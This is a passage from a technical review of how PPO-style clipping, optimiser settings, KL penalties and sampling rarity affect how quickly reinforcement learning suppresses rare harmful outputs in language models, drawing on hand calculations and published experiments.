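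Logit errors change the ratio most for rare tokens. In BF16, the largest error in any token's logit averaged about 0.26. If a token with probability 0.99 has its logit lowered by that much, its ratio is 0.997. For a token with probability 0.00001, the ratio is 0.77, which is already below the clip range, so a penalty on it would have no effect from the first step. Few tokens have errors that large, but some have larger ones. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a small average difference in probability but differences of up to 1.0 for extreme tokens, which means that one program gave a token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0.

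The usual remedy is to recompute the old probabilities with the training software. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as two ratios. PPO clips the update ratio, which compares the trainer's current probability with its old one and starts at 1. The mismatch ratio compares the trainer's old probability with the sampler's. Recomputing took roughly 15% of the compute per step in Zhang and colleagues' set-up.

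Trainers can then correct for the mismatch with truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's gradient by the mismatch ratio, up to a cap. A penalised token with a mismatch ratio of 0.77 keeps 77% of its gradient instead of losing all of it. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the numerical gap stays roughly constant during training, so developers can't rely on further training to remove it.

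Even recomputed ratios can be inaccurate. When Li and colleagues' training software grouped the same texts into batches of different shapes, the starting ratios for the most affected 1% of tokens differed from 1 by at least 3% to 12%. Identical batches in the same order gave ratios of exactly 1.

### What sets the speed when clipping is idle

If clipping seldom acts, other parts of the training recipe, starting with the learning rate, decide how far a penalised token falls. Li and colleagues show that the spread of the ratios within a round grows in proportion to the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.000001, 99% of tokens stayed within about 10% of their old probability through all eight steps, so clipping was not the main limit on how fast they changed. A forbidden token that fell by 10% in each round that sampled it would need about 22 such rounds to become ten times rarer, compared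 with about ten if every round took its ratio to 0.8.

A larger penalty helps less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues note that Adam adjusts for recent gradient sizes, so the size of an update depends little on the scale of the gradient.

A hand calculation gives the limit on how far a single enormous penalty can move each parameter. With Adam's common settings (0.9 and 0.999, as in GrepSeek), a new gradient enters the running average of gradients with a weight of 0.1, and its square enters the running average of squared gradients with a weight of 0.001. If the penalty's gradient is far larger than all earlier ones, each parameter moves by 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2 learning rates, on the first step. Momentum brings the total to about 32 learning rates over later steps, whether the penalty is a thousand or a million. The penalty also raises the average of squared gradients, which shrinks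 later updates. After a gradient a thousand times the usual size, that average takes about 7,000 steps to return to near its ordinary level, and it takes longer after a larger gradient.

A gradient-norm limit reduces this movement much further. GrepSeek and MIND both set the limit at 1.0. Suppose ordinary batches have a gradient norm of 0.5, and a completion with a very large penalty raises one batch's norm to 500. The trainer scales that gradient down to a norm of 1.0 before passing it to Adam. If the gradient is spread over the parameters in the usual proportions, the total movement is then about two learning rates per parameter instead of 32, which is as much as two ordinary batches would cause.

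The large penalty still helps in one way, by directing nearly all of the update toward suppressing the forbidden completion, which would normally get only a small share as one completion among hundreds. The penalty must also remain large after any earlier rescaling of advantages.

Developers could raise the learning rate to speed up suppression, but training would soon become unstable. When Li and colleagues trained without clipping, higher learning rates generally led to earlier collapse. They tested a gradient-norm limit of 1.0 in one run, which still failed after about 36,000 completions, in line with runs without the limit.

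### What a low clip fraction can hide

Li and colleagues found that clipping delayed collapse in their experiments, even though a clip fraction of 0.1% suggests it would hardly matter. At their highest learning rates, runs without clipping collapsed after 30,000 to 50,000 completions. With small batches, clipped runs lasted roughly twice as long before collapse. With large batches, clipped runs lasted for all 98,000 completions, and at twice the learning rate they lasted about four times as long as unclipped ones.

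They replayed saved models on identical data with and without clipping to find out how so few tokens could have such a large effect. In the large-batch runs, clipping removed about 0.5% of tokens, and the combined gradient of those tokens was 50% to 70% as long as the full gradient. In the small-batch runs, it removed 0.05% of tokens, and their combined gradient was 10% to 20% as long as the full gradient.

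Most tokens barely contribute to the gradient because the model already gives them a probability near 1. In one example from *DCPO*, after about 60 steps of training a 7-billion-parameter model, about 95% of generated tokens had a probability above 0.9. The ratio of such a token can't rise above 1.11, so clipping at ε = 0.2 never limits a reward for it, and penalties rarely move the ratio far either. If all the clipped tokens are among the other 5%, an overall clip fraction of 0.1% means that clipping affects 2% of the tokens still open to change.

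A single forbidden token barely changes the average clip fraction. In the four-pass summarisation set-up, each batch has 512 completions, or 25,600 tokens if we assume 50 per completion. If the first pass lowers the forbidden token's ratio to 0.75 and other updates don't raise it again, clipping removes the token's penalty from the remaining three passes. This adds only 0.004 percentage points to the clip fraction on each of those passes. A developer who wants to know whether clipping is holding back a particular penalty therefore has to log the ratios of the penalised tokens.

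## How long does it take to suppress a rare catastrophic completion?

Most of the time needed to suppress a rare completion is spent waiting for the model to produce it, because training directly penalises only what the model writes. If the model produced the completion in every round, a limit of 20% per round would not be a serious obstacle, since cutting the probability by 20% each round takes it from 10^-2 to 10^-9 in 73 rounds. But a model that writes 512 completions per round produces one with probability 10^-4 in only about one round in 20, and one with probability 10^-9 in about one round in two million.

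### A model of many rounds

This section uses a hand calculation, not a published result. Suppose each completion has probability p of being the forbidden one. Whenever the forbidden completion appears, training multiplies p by the suppression factor f. Otherwise, p stays the same.

The model writes 1/p completions on average before the forbidden one appears. After each appearance p is smaller, so the next wait is 1/f times as long. Going from p₀ to p₁ in n appearances therefore takes an expected

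1/p₀ + 1/(p₀f) + … + 1/(p₀f^(n−1)) = f/(1 − f) · (1/p₁ − 1/p₀)

completions, where p₁ = p₀f^n. The right-hand side is the usual sum of a geometric series.

Reducing the completion's probability from 10^-4 to 10^-7 takes 31 appearances if each one multiplies the probability by f = 0.8. That requires about 40 million completions, or some 78,000 rounds of 512. With f = 0.001, it takes one appearance, which comes after about 10,000 completions, or 20 rounds. The limit therefore makes the reduction take about 4,000 times as many completions.

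The last stage, reducing the catastrophic completion's probability from 10^-6 to 10^-7, takes 36 million of the 40 million completions. The total varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 13 million.

The same model shows how p declines as training goes on. Each completion has a chance p of being the forbidden one, and if it is, 1/p grows by (1/f − 1)/p. The two p's cancel, so 1/p grows by an average of (1 − f)/f per completion, however rare the output has become. After N completions, roughly,

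1/p = 1/p₀ + N · (1 − f)/f

With the limit, at f = 0.8, p eventually falls as about 4/N, so each halving of p requires doubling the total number of completions. Without the limit, at f = 0.001, p drops from 10^-4 to 10^-7 at the first appearance and then stays there for about 10 million completions.

Actual training runs are short by this standard. In Zhang and colleagues' 800-round Countdown runs, the model wrote about 820,000 completions. Over such a run, a forbidden output with a starting probability of 10^-4 would fall to about 5 × 10^-6 with f = 0.8, and to 10^-7 or less with f = 0.001. If it started at 10^-7, the model would have a 92% chance of never producing it, in which case the clip range would make no difference.

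### Changing the assumptions

A suppression factor of 0.8 applies if the harm depends on one token and that token's ratio stops exactly at the edge of the clip range. The next table shows how long the same reduction, from 10^-4 to 10^-7 or lower, takes under other assumptions.

| Effect of each appearance | f | Appearances | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive token falls by 10% | 0.9 | 66 | 94 million |
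| One decisive token falls by 20% | 0.8 | 31 | 40 million |
| Three decisive tokens fall by 20% each | 0.51 | 11 | 17 million |
| One step overshoots to a ratio of 0.14 | 0.14 | 4 | 4.2 million |
| All 20 tokens fall by 20% each | 0.012 | 2 | 880,000 |
| A very large penalty acts without limit | 0.001 | 1 | 10,000 |

The first row is closest to the low learning rates common in language-model training, where clipping rarely acts and removing it wouldn't speed up suppression. The 20-token row shows the best case from multiplying probabilities across tokens, and it holds only if the lost probability doesn't go to other wordings of the same harmful answer.

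The model also leaves out repeated appearances within a round. At a probability of 10^-2, a batch of 512 contains about five copies of the output, but clipping limits their combined effect, so p still falls by about 20% per round unless the ratio overshoots. After seven or eight rounds, p is near 1/512 and the output no longer appears in every batch. Getting from there to 10^-9 takes about 4 billion completions, or nearly 8 million rounds. If the output appeared in every round, the entire drop from 10^-2 to 10^-9 would take 73 rounds.

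A more important omission is the effect of training on other outputs. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that an output the model never writes can still become less likely, either because training raises the probability of other outputs or because it penalises similar ones and the effect generalises.

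Even a small effect from penalties on similar outputs can outweigh the direct penalty. At p = 10^-6, direct penalties with f = 0.8 lower the output's probability by only about 0.01% per round on average. If penalties on similar outputs lowered it by 0.1% every round, reducing it from 10^-4 to 10^-7 would take about 3.5 million completions instead of 40 million, even if the forbidden output never appeared.

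Zhao and colleagues found some indirect evidence for such carry-over in a model with 135 million parameters. They counted an output as bad if its reward was below −5. An extra penalty on all outputs with rewards below −3 reduced bad outputs more than a penalty on the bad outputs alone, and they suspect generalisation is the reason. A developer can't expect much carry-over to a catastrophic completion that resembles nothing else in training.

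### Slow convergence without clipping

A decline in proportion to 1/N also occurs without clipping. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) study the plain policy gradient with exact gradients, so there is no sampling noise. They prove that the shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates, and that it can't shrink faster.

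With one logit per action, each gradient update changes an action's logit by the step size times the action's probability times its advantage, so a rare bad action's logit changes very little. With two actions whose rewards differ by Δ and a step size of η, 1/p for the bad action grows by about 2ηΔ per update. A penalty ten times as large makes this growth ten times as fast, but p still falls only as 1/t, where t is the number of updates. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) extends this slow rate to every constant step size and gives an adaptive step size that avoids it.

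In Mei and colleagues' analysis, adding an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for staying random, makes convergence exponentially fast, but the policy it converges to still gives the bad action some probability. With two actions whose rewards differ by 1 and a bonus weight of 0.1, that probability settles at about 4.5 × 10^-5.

Convergence proofs for PPO itself give the clip range a minor role. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2023) finds that ε affects only the constant in front of the convergence rate, which is 1/√T after T iterations. The many-round model is similar in that f enters only through the constant f/(1 − f). But that constant is 4 for f = 0.8 and 0.001 for f = 0.001, a 4,000-fold difference that matters when the goal is to suppress a catastrophic output. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) also account for reused batches and early stopping in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic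 Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*. Their guarantees concern how close the policy comes to a stationary point and how accurate its value function is, neither of which determines the probability of one rare action.

Theory also gives a reason to be wary of reacting very strongly to single samples. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) considers algorithms that learn only from their own samples and respond to good and bad actions with similar speed. Such an algorithm can be certain to converge to the best policy only if it converges no faster than 1/t. If it converges faster, it has some chance of settling permanently on a bad policy, because a run of unlucky samples can make it favor a mediocre action so strongly that it never samples the best one again.

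That paper describes an exception that seems relevant here. If the algorithm's baseline lies between the best and second-best rewards, every inferior action becomes less likely each time it is sampled, and convergence is certain and exponentially fast. A reliable detector of catastrophic outputs would provide part of the knowledge needed to set such a baseline, because the trainer could identify which samples need a drastic response, though not which harmless answer is best.

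Learning can be much slower still when the *good* answer is rare. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes problems in which the policy gradient takes exponentially long because the best action's probability is close to zero. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that this can happen even when the starting model gives the best response a probability of at least 1/6. In their example, training makes that response exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. So the time needed to replace a harmful answer may also depend on whether the model still writes the safe one.

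### An experiment that tracked bad outputs

Zhao and colleagues measured something close to the quantity in the many-round model. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a" and let it write at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the probability that an output contained a token from a list of mostly swear words, instead of estimating it from samples.

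PPO and RLOO (an unclipped policy gradient that compares each completion with the average of the others) both reduced the probability of bad outputs quickly at first and then hardly any further. A 1/N decline would look much like this, although the paper doesn't fit a curve. Zhao and colleagues attribute the slowdown to sampling, since bad outputs are seldom sampled and penalised once they become rare.

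Clipping can't explain the slowdown, because the PPO runs used one epoch per batch and were equivalent to an algorithm without clipping. Every penalty therefore acted at full strength. These runs are the best direct evidence that rarity alone can stall suppression.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a baseline with larger penalties, which subtracted an extra term that grew exponentially as the reward got worse. They expected the same difficulty, because a larger penalty has no effect until the model samples the output.

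The paper's own method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to produce bad outputs and then lowers the main model's probability of writing them. On the two-token task, it made bad outputs much less likely than PPO or RLOO did, with nearly the same average reward. By the end, the main model was writing things like "member member", and the second model had learned to follow the same openings with vulgar words. With a KL penalty added to the task, RePULSe also lowered the probability of a bad output further than the enlarged penalties did, at a similar overall return.

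They repeated the comparison on more realistic tasks, using 20,000 prompts and models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. Training the second model roughly doubles the work, so RePULSe got only half as many updates to the main model as the other methods. It still gave a better trade-off between average return and bad outputs, particularly at the lowest rates of bad outputs. But these tests can't measure very rare failures. In the 135-million-parameter test, each trained model generated 50,000 completions, too few to tell a rate of one in a million from zero.

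These experiments vary the size of the penalty but not the clip range ε. No published experiment seems to vary ε and track the probability of a rare forbidden output, so the many-round model's prediction that clipping slows suppression 4,000-fold is untested.

### Relapse

The model assumes that p stays constant while the output goes unsampled. In a network that shares parameters across outputs, p may rise again, because nothing in the batch counteracts the increase. One mechanism, noted in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026), is that penalising a sampled token moves probability to unsampled tokens. If penalising a clumsy token lowers its probability from 0.3 to 0.24 and the other tokens' probabilities rise proportionally, a forbidden token at the same position becomes about 9% more likely.

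Even a slow rise in p limits how rare the output can become. Suppose p rises by 0.1% per round and each appearance of the output cuts it by 20%. With 512 completions per round, the two effects balance when p averages about 9 in a million, and more training doesn't reduce it further. If each appearance instead cuts p a thousandfold, the balance is at about 3 in ten million. By limiting each cut, clipping would then affect how rare the output finally becomes as well as how quickly it gets there.

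The swings can be far larger than 0.1% in game-playing agents. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes an experiment in which a human overseer blocked catastrophic actions during the first hours of play, and a trained classifier then took over the blocking. The agent received a large negative reward for each attempt, yet after mastering Pong it still tried a catastrophic action about once in 100 episodes. Its probability of doing so kept moving between 10^-9 and 0.3.

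To find the cause, the researchers switched off learning and, separately, the randomness in the agent's choices.

| Agent's choices | Catastrophes per episode, learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random, by probability | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while the agent kept learning, but stopping its learning did. The researchers conclude that the agent was forgetting what it had learned about catastrophes. Its algorithm had no ratio clipping, so penalties were unlimited, but they still didn't prevent relapse.

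*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes the same cycle in agents that learn the value of each action. An agent learns to avoid a catastrophic state, stops visiting it, forgets about it and goes back. As a remedy, a separate model predicts whether a catastrophe is imminent, and training penalises the agent in proportion to the prediction. The agent can then be penalised even in rounds without a catastrophe.

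Both experiments used small networks trained on games. A pretrained language model may forget less or differently, and the size of the effect for forbidden completions is unknown. A developer could measure it with little compute by storing a few forbidden completions and calculating their probabilities after every round, which doesn't require the model to produce them.

### Making the output appear more often

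Since 1/p sets the waiting time, sampling the output more often can save more time than removing the clip limit. One way to do this is to choose prompts that provoke the output. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates a separate probability of bad behavior for each prompt. It finds that the highest probabilities in a sample of prompts grow with the number of prompts, predictably enough to forecast failures across up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested.

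Training can take far fewer completions when some prompts produce the forbidden output much more often than others. Suppose an overall rate of 10^-4 comes entirely from 1% of prompts, on which the rate is 10^-2. With f = 0.8, training on those prompts alone takes about 400,000 completions for a thousandfold reduction, instead of 40 million. This works only if the developer can find those prompts and no others produce the output.

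Finding an output that is too rare to turn up in ordinary sampling requires a better search method. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used *importance sampling*, which draws the cases of interest more often than they occur and gives each a smaller weight to compensate. Their methods searched for inputs that lead small models to a chosen output token, and estimated the token's probability better than plain sampling did. They also explain that training a model to minimise such an estimate would generalise adversarial training. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work for probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5.

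Developers need such estimates even if suppression is fast. If p starts at 10^-4, the forbidden completion first appears after about 10,000 completions, and with f = 0.001 that one appearance lowers p to 10^-7. But confirming by plain sampling, with 95% confidence, that p is below 10^-7 takes about 30 million completions with no appearances.

Researchers in control have similar methods for rare failures. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) train the simulated environment to steer the agent towards failure, and estimate failure rates with orders of magnitude fewer samples than other methods need. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) learn which actions to sample in each state so that failures become common. Both groups measure the failure rate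 of a finished policy, but a trainer could use the failures they find as training data.

If a second model supplies the forbidden completion and the PPO trainer takes the old probabilities from that model, the ratio starts far below 1. For example, if a decisive token has probability 0.01 under the second model and 0.0001 under the policy, its ratio is 0.01. Its advantage is negative, so clipping removes the penalty before the first step. RePULSe avoids this by lowering the log-probability of bad outputs directly, without a clipped ratio. It also scales its importance weights to add up to 1 for each prompt, so the total push against the sampled outputs doesn't shrink as they become rare.

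Ordinary importance weights shrink the effect of each rare event when it is sampled more often than it really happens. *FIRE* (2022), which trains a system to cope with server failures, simulates extra failures and multiplies each one's effect on learning by its true probability divided by its simulated probability. This makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. With clipping, spreading a penalty out like this could also speed up suppression. A single penalty of 1,000 can lose most of its effect to the clip limit, but the limit resets each round, so a thousand penalties of 1 in separate rounds can keep lowering the output's probability.

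### How far suppression goes in the end

A penalty's size can matter even if clipping hides it from every individual step, because it affects where training stops. Many recipes include a KL penalty of weight β that holds the policy near the starting model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the policy that maximises reward minus this penalty:

optimal probability = starting probability · exp(reward/β) / Z

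Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a forbidden answer relative to an ordinary answer to the same prompt therefore falls to exp(−penalty/β) times its starting value, where the penalty is the difference between their rewards.

| KL weight β | Share kept, penalty of 1 | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 4 × 10^-44 | 10^-4343 |
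| 1 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 10^-434 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 4 × 10^-44 |

The KL penalty acts like a bonus added to the reward once an output is less likely than it was under the starting model, and the bonus grows as the output gets rarer. With β = 0.2 and a reward penalty of 1 on the forbidden output, the two cancel when the output falls to 0.7% of its starting probability, which takes 23 appearances if each one lowers the probability by 20%. With a reward penalty of 1,000, each appearance still lowers the probability by 20%, but the decline continues for more than 22,000 appearances, far more than any training run would include.

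Either the KL end point or the shortage of samples can therefore limit how far an output's probability falls. In a run of 820,000 completions with f = 0.8, the probability would fall from 10^-4 to about 5 × 10^-6 if the shortage of samples were the only limit. With β = 1 and a penalty of 1 on the output, the KL penalty stops the fall earlier, at about 4 × 10^-5, and a larger penalty on the output would lower that end point. With β = 0.1, the end point is about 5 × 10^-9, which the run never approaches, so a larger penalty on the output would help only if it also made each step larger.

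The KL penalty weights (β) that Zhao and colleagues chose show how much this varies. For their 135-million-parameter model, β was 0.2, and an output scoring −5 would keep about 10^-22 of its original probability relative to one scoring 5. For the larger model, β was 2, and an output scoring −7 would keep about 0.25% of its original probability relative to one scoring 5. They point out that making bad outputs less likely than they are at the optimum necessarily gives up some return, since the optimum is by definition the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty.

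In GRPO, the end point depends on the rescaled advantages, so penalties of 1 and 1,000 may lead to the same end point.

Developers can also move the end point by periodically resetting the reference model to the current policy. Huang and colleagues show that if each stage of training between resets reaches its optimum, t stages multiply the starting probability by exp(t · reward/β), up to normalisation. With β = 1 and a penalty of 1, a forbidden output keeps 37% of its relative probability after one stage and about 0.005% after ten. Later stages take longer to reach their optimum if they rely on the model's own samples, because the forbidden output is rarer at the start of each one.

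## What happens when the limit on downward moves is loosened?

Removing the lower edge of the clip range for rare tokens sped up early learning in one set of language-model experiments, but training later deteriorated. Also removing the upper edge for those tokens prevented the deterioration. Other methods have no cut-off for any token and let the penalty fade instead, with mixed results. All these experiments measured performance on mathematics, programming or instruction-following, or used a reward model's rating. None tracked the probability of a catastrophic output, so they are only indirect evidence about suppression.

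### Limiting probability mass instead of ratios

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the main argument for loosening the limit. It starts from the total variation between the old and new policies at one position in the text, which equals half the average of |w − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy. PPO checks |w − 1| only for the token the model wrote. This single sample gives a noisy estimate of the average and is far too sensitive to rare tokens.

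PPO allows a token's probability to fall from 0.99 to 0.80 because the ratio is 0.81, although this moves 0.19 of the probability mass. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 moves only about 0.01 of the mass but triggers clipping because the ratio is 100. The rare token in Qi and colleagues' example becomes more likely, but the contrast is more extreme when a rare token becomes less likely. Removing a token with probability 0.0001 altogether would move 1,900 times less mass than the fall from 0.99 to 0.80, yet PPO stops lowering the token's probability once it has fallen by a fifth.

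Their algorithm, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), replaces the test on the ratio with a test on the distribution. A penalised token loses its gradient only if its ratio is below 1 and the divergence D between the old and new distributions at that position exceeds a threshold δ. The rule for rewarded tokens is the same with a ratio above 1. Calculating D over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so DPPO compares just two outcomes, the sampled token a and everything else:

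- total variation: D = |old(a) − new(a)|
- KL divergence: D = old(a) · log( old(a) / new(a) ) + (1 − old(a)) · log( (1 − old(a)) / (1 − new(a)) )

A version that tracked the 20 most probable tokens performed about the same.

With a total variation threshold of 0.2, a penalised token that started with a probability below 0.2 never loses its gradient, because its probability can't fall by as much as 0.2. The next table gives the ratio at which each rule stops pushing a penalised token down, calculated by hand for two of the thresholds that Qi and colleagues used.

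| Old probability | PPO | DPPO, total variation 0.2 | DPPO, KL 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | no limit | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | no limit | 0.0025 |
| 0.0001 | 0.80 | no limit | below 10^-217 |

For common tokens, the KL version is stricter than PPO. The total variation version isn't, and at 0.2 it would let through the very fall from 0.99 to 0.80 that Qi and colleagues warn about. (Some of their runs used 0.15, which would stop it at 0.84.)

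DPPO's benefit depends on the token's probability at its position, not on how often the harmful completion appears overall. Suppose a model complies with a certain dangerous request 90% of the time, but only one prompt in 100,000 contains that request. The completion is rare overall, but its opening token is common in that context. DPPO would stop lowering the token's probability at a ratio of 0.78 or 0.87, so it would suppress the behavior about as slowly as PPO does. DPPO helps when the model rarely chooses the harmful token even in the dangerous context.

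*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same limits differently. It computes the lowest and highest ratios one token could have while the whole distribution stays within a given KL divergence of the old one, and clips at those values. At these extremes, the other tokens keep their old proportions relative to one another, so the calculation again needs only the token's probability and the total probability of the others. The last column of the table lists the lower limits for the paper's usual threshold of 0.05.

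Li and colleagues designed BandPO to let the probability of rare good tokens rise faster, but it also lets the probability of rare penalised tokens fall faster. On four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, BandPO's average score on three mathematics competitions was 0.8 to 3.1 points higher than that of GRPO with a clip range of 0.8 to 1.28. When Li and colleagues widened BandPO's limits for common tokens to match that fixed range, the average fell on every model. In the run whose clipping they analysed, BandPO clipped about as many tokens as ordinary GRPO. The benefit therefore seems to come from loosening the limits on rare tokens and tightening them on common ones, rather than from clipping less.

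*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) keeps a KL limit at each position but never cuts off a gradient. If the new distribution has moved too far, TROLL finds the nearest distribution within the limit and trains on that one. Its KL divergence averages the log ratio over the new policy instead of the old, so deleting a token with probability p adds only −log(1 − p), or about 0.0001 for a token at 0.0001. A forbidden token can therefore vanish without using up the limit. But if changes to other tokens at the same position exceed the limit, TROLL moves the whole distribution back towards the old one, which restores some of the forbidden token's probability. Compared with clipping, TROLL raised success rates by roughly 3 to 10 points in mathematics and 7 to 18 points in programming.

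### Removing one edge or both

To see how much the clipping of rare tokens matters, Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the mathematics problems released with DAPO. Their baseline was GRPO with a clip range of 0.8 to 1.28. Clipping mostly affected tokens that had a probability below 0.15 when the model generated them. These tokens often came at positions with high *entropy*, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.

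They then removed one or both edges of the clip range, but only for tokens with an old probability below 0.1.

| Edge removed for rare tokens | Effect on learning | Effect on stability |
|---|---|---|
| Upper only | little gain | entropy stayed high |
| Lower only | much faster at first | reward later fell as entropy collapsed |
| Both | faster | stable |

Removing both edges, which is close to what DPPO does, worked best. The gain from removing only the lower edge supports the view that PPO discards useful penalties on rare tokens. Qi and colleagues conclude that the lower edge matters more for learning speed than the upper edge, which had received most of the attention.

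They also listed the tokens that clipping affected most often in a 4-billion-parameter model's penalised answers. The list includes numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "However", "Wait" and "Thus", and they argue that clipping blocks the necessary suppression of these tokens in faulty reasoning. But "the", "a" and the comma are also near the top. The list doesn't adjust for how often each token occurs, so it is weak evidence that clipping especially affects the important ones.

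Loosening the limit might help suppress a forbidden completion much less than these results suggest, because clipping seldom removes the completion's penalty when training makes one pass over each batch. Clipping is more likely to affect the word "However", since many wrong answers in a batch can contain it and earlier updates can therefore easily push its ratio below 0.8.

DPPO would still help if the trainer took the old probabilities from the text-generating software. Rounding differences can put a rare token's ratio at 0.77 before the first step, and PPO then discards the penalty. DPPO keeps it because the absolute difference between 0.00001 and 0.0000077 is negligible. Recomputing the old probabilities also avoids the problem, but Qi and colleagues found that this made training less stable. When they measured movement from the recomputed probabilities, the gap between the two programs'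 probabilities grew until training collapsed, even under DPPO.

DPPO lets training remove a forbidden token quickly, but because it also removes the upper edge, a grading error can promote the token quickly too. Suppose the grader misses the harm in a completion and gives it a positive advantage. If a token in that completion has probability 0.0001, PPO stops raising it once it reaches 0.00012, while DPPO with a threshold of 0.2 would keep raising it until it reached about 0.2.

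### Why the lower edge preserves variety

In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the entropy collapse. They prove in a simplified model that when one token holds nearly all the probability at a position, clipping at the lower edge usually raises entropy and clipping at the upper edge usually lowers it. Such positions are common in language models. In a 3-billion-parameter model, one token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps.

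At such positions, the tokens whose ratios fall below 0.8 are nearly always the unlikely ones. The lower clipping bound stops further penalties on them, which keeps some probability spread among the alternatives. Without the bound, the penalties continue and the most likely token gains the probability the others lose.

Park and colleagues checked this by copying a model partway through training and giving each copy the same next update with different edges switched on. The lower edge raised entropy by about 0.0005 to 0.0006, and the upper edge lowered it by about 0.0015. These changes are small, but they come from a single update.

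They also removed the lower edge for all tokens while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, with three runs per setting. Average accuracy fell from 38.0% to 35.6%, and the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 53.5% to 50.2%. Scores varied between runs by roughly as much as these differences, so the harm is plausible but not firmly established. Removing the upper edge instead raised the share of problems solved at least once to 58.5%.

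Lower entropy is partly desirable when suppressing a forbidden token, because unlikely tokens become even less likely. But useful rare tokens disappear too, because GRPO penalises every token in a wrong answer. A trainer could avoid most of this loss by removing the lower clipping limit only for completions that a detector marks as catastrophic, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Letting the penalty fade

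*Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization* (CISPO) has no point at which a penalised token's gradient drops to zero. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the company MiniMax, introduced it after finding that GRPO's clipping cut off rare tokens such as "Wait" and "Recheck" after the first of 16 updates per batch. That complaint was about the upper edge, but CISPO changes both. Each token's gradient is

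min(w, cap) · A · ∇log π(a)

and the trainer treats the first factor as a fixed weight. Above the cap, the weight stops growing but the gradient remains, unlike in dual-clip PPO, where it vanishes. Below a ratio of 0.8, the push on a penalised token weakens in proportion to the ratio. It has half its original strength at 0.5 and 14% at 0.14. DPPO treats rare penalised tokens the same way.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) explicitly sets the lower bound on the weight to zero. If the bound were raised to 0.8, a penalised token would still be pushed down with a weight of at least 0.8, however improbable it had become. PPO's lower clip at 0.8 has the opposite effect, because it stops pushing the token down once the ratio falls below that value.

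*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows why the downward push on a penalised completion needs to fade as the completion becomes unlikely. If it doesn't, the objective keeps improving without limit as the completion's log-probability falls towards minus infinity. The parameters then keep moving long after the completion's probability is negligible, which damages everything else the model does. This happens when training keeps reusing old samples. It doesn't happen when every sample is fresh, because the model hardly ever generates a completion that has become that unlikely.

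TOPR gives a penalised completion a weight equal to its ratio, up to a maximum of 1. The TOPR paper proves that this keeps the objective bounded and that setting any minimum weight above zero does not. Rewarded completions always have a weight of 1, so that good but unlikely answers can recover quickly.

The TOPR paper tests the method by training Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, using 16 solutions per problem that the model had written before training began. The unweighted policy gradient improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its solutions didn't state an answer in the required form. PPO with ε = 0.2 soon stopped improving because most samples had left the clip range, while TOPR kept improving. Penalizing wrong answers as well as rewarding right ones also gave much better results than learning from right ones alone.

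The following hand calculation compares these rules on the earlier two-action example. The forbidden action starts at a probability of 0.01, the step size times the penalty is 0.05, and all steps reuse one sample. The second row shows the results for SPO's quadratic penalty, described earlier.

| Push on the action | Ratio after 10 steps | Ratio after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stops below 0.8 (PPO) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
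| Reverses below 0.8 (quadratic penalty) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fades with the ratio (CISPO, DPPO, TOPR) | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Stays constant (plain policy gradient) | 0.37 | 0.00005 |

A fading push suppresses the output almost as much as a constant push over ten steps on the same sample, but much less over a hundred. Few language-model trainers reuse a sample that often.

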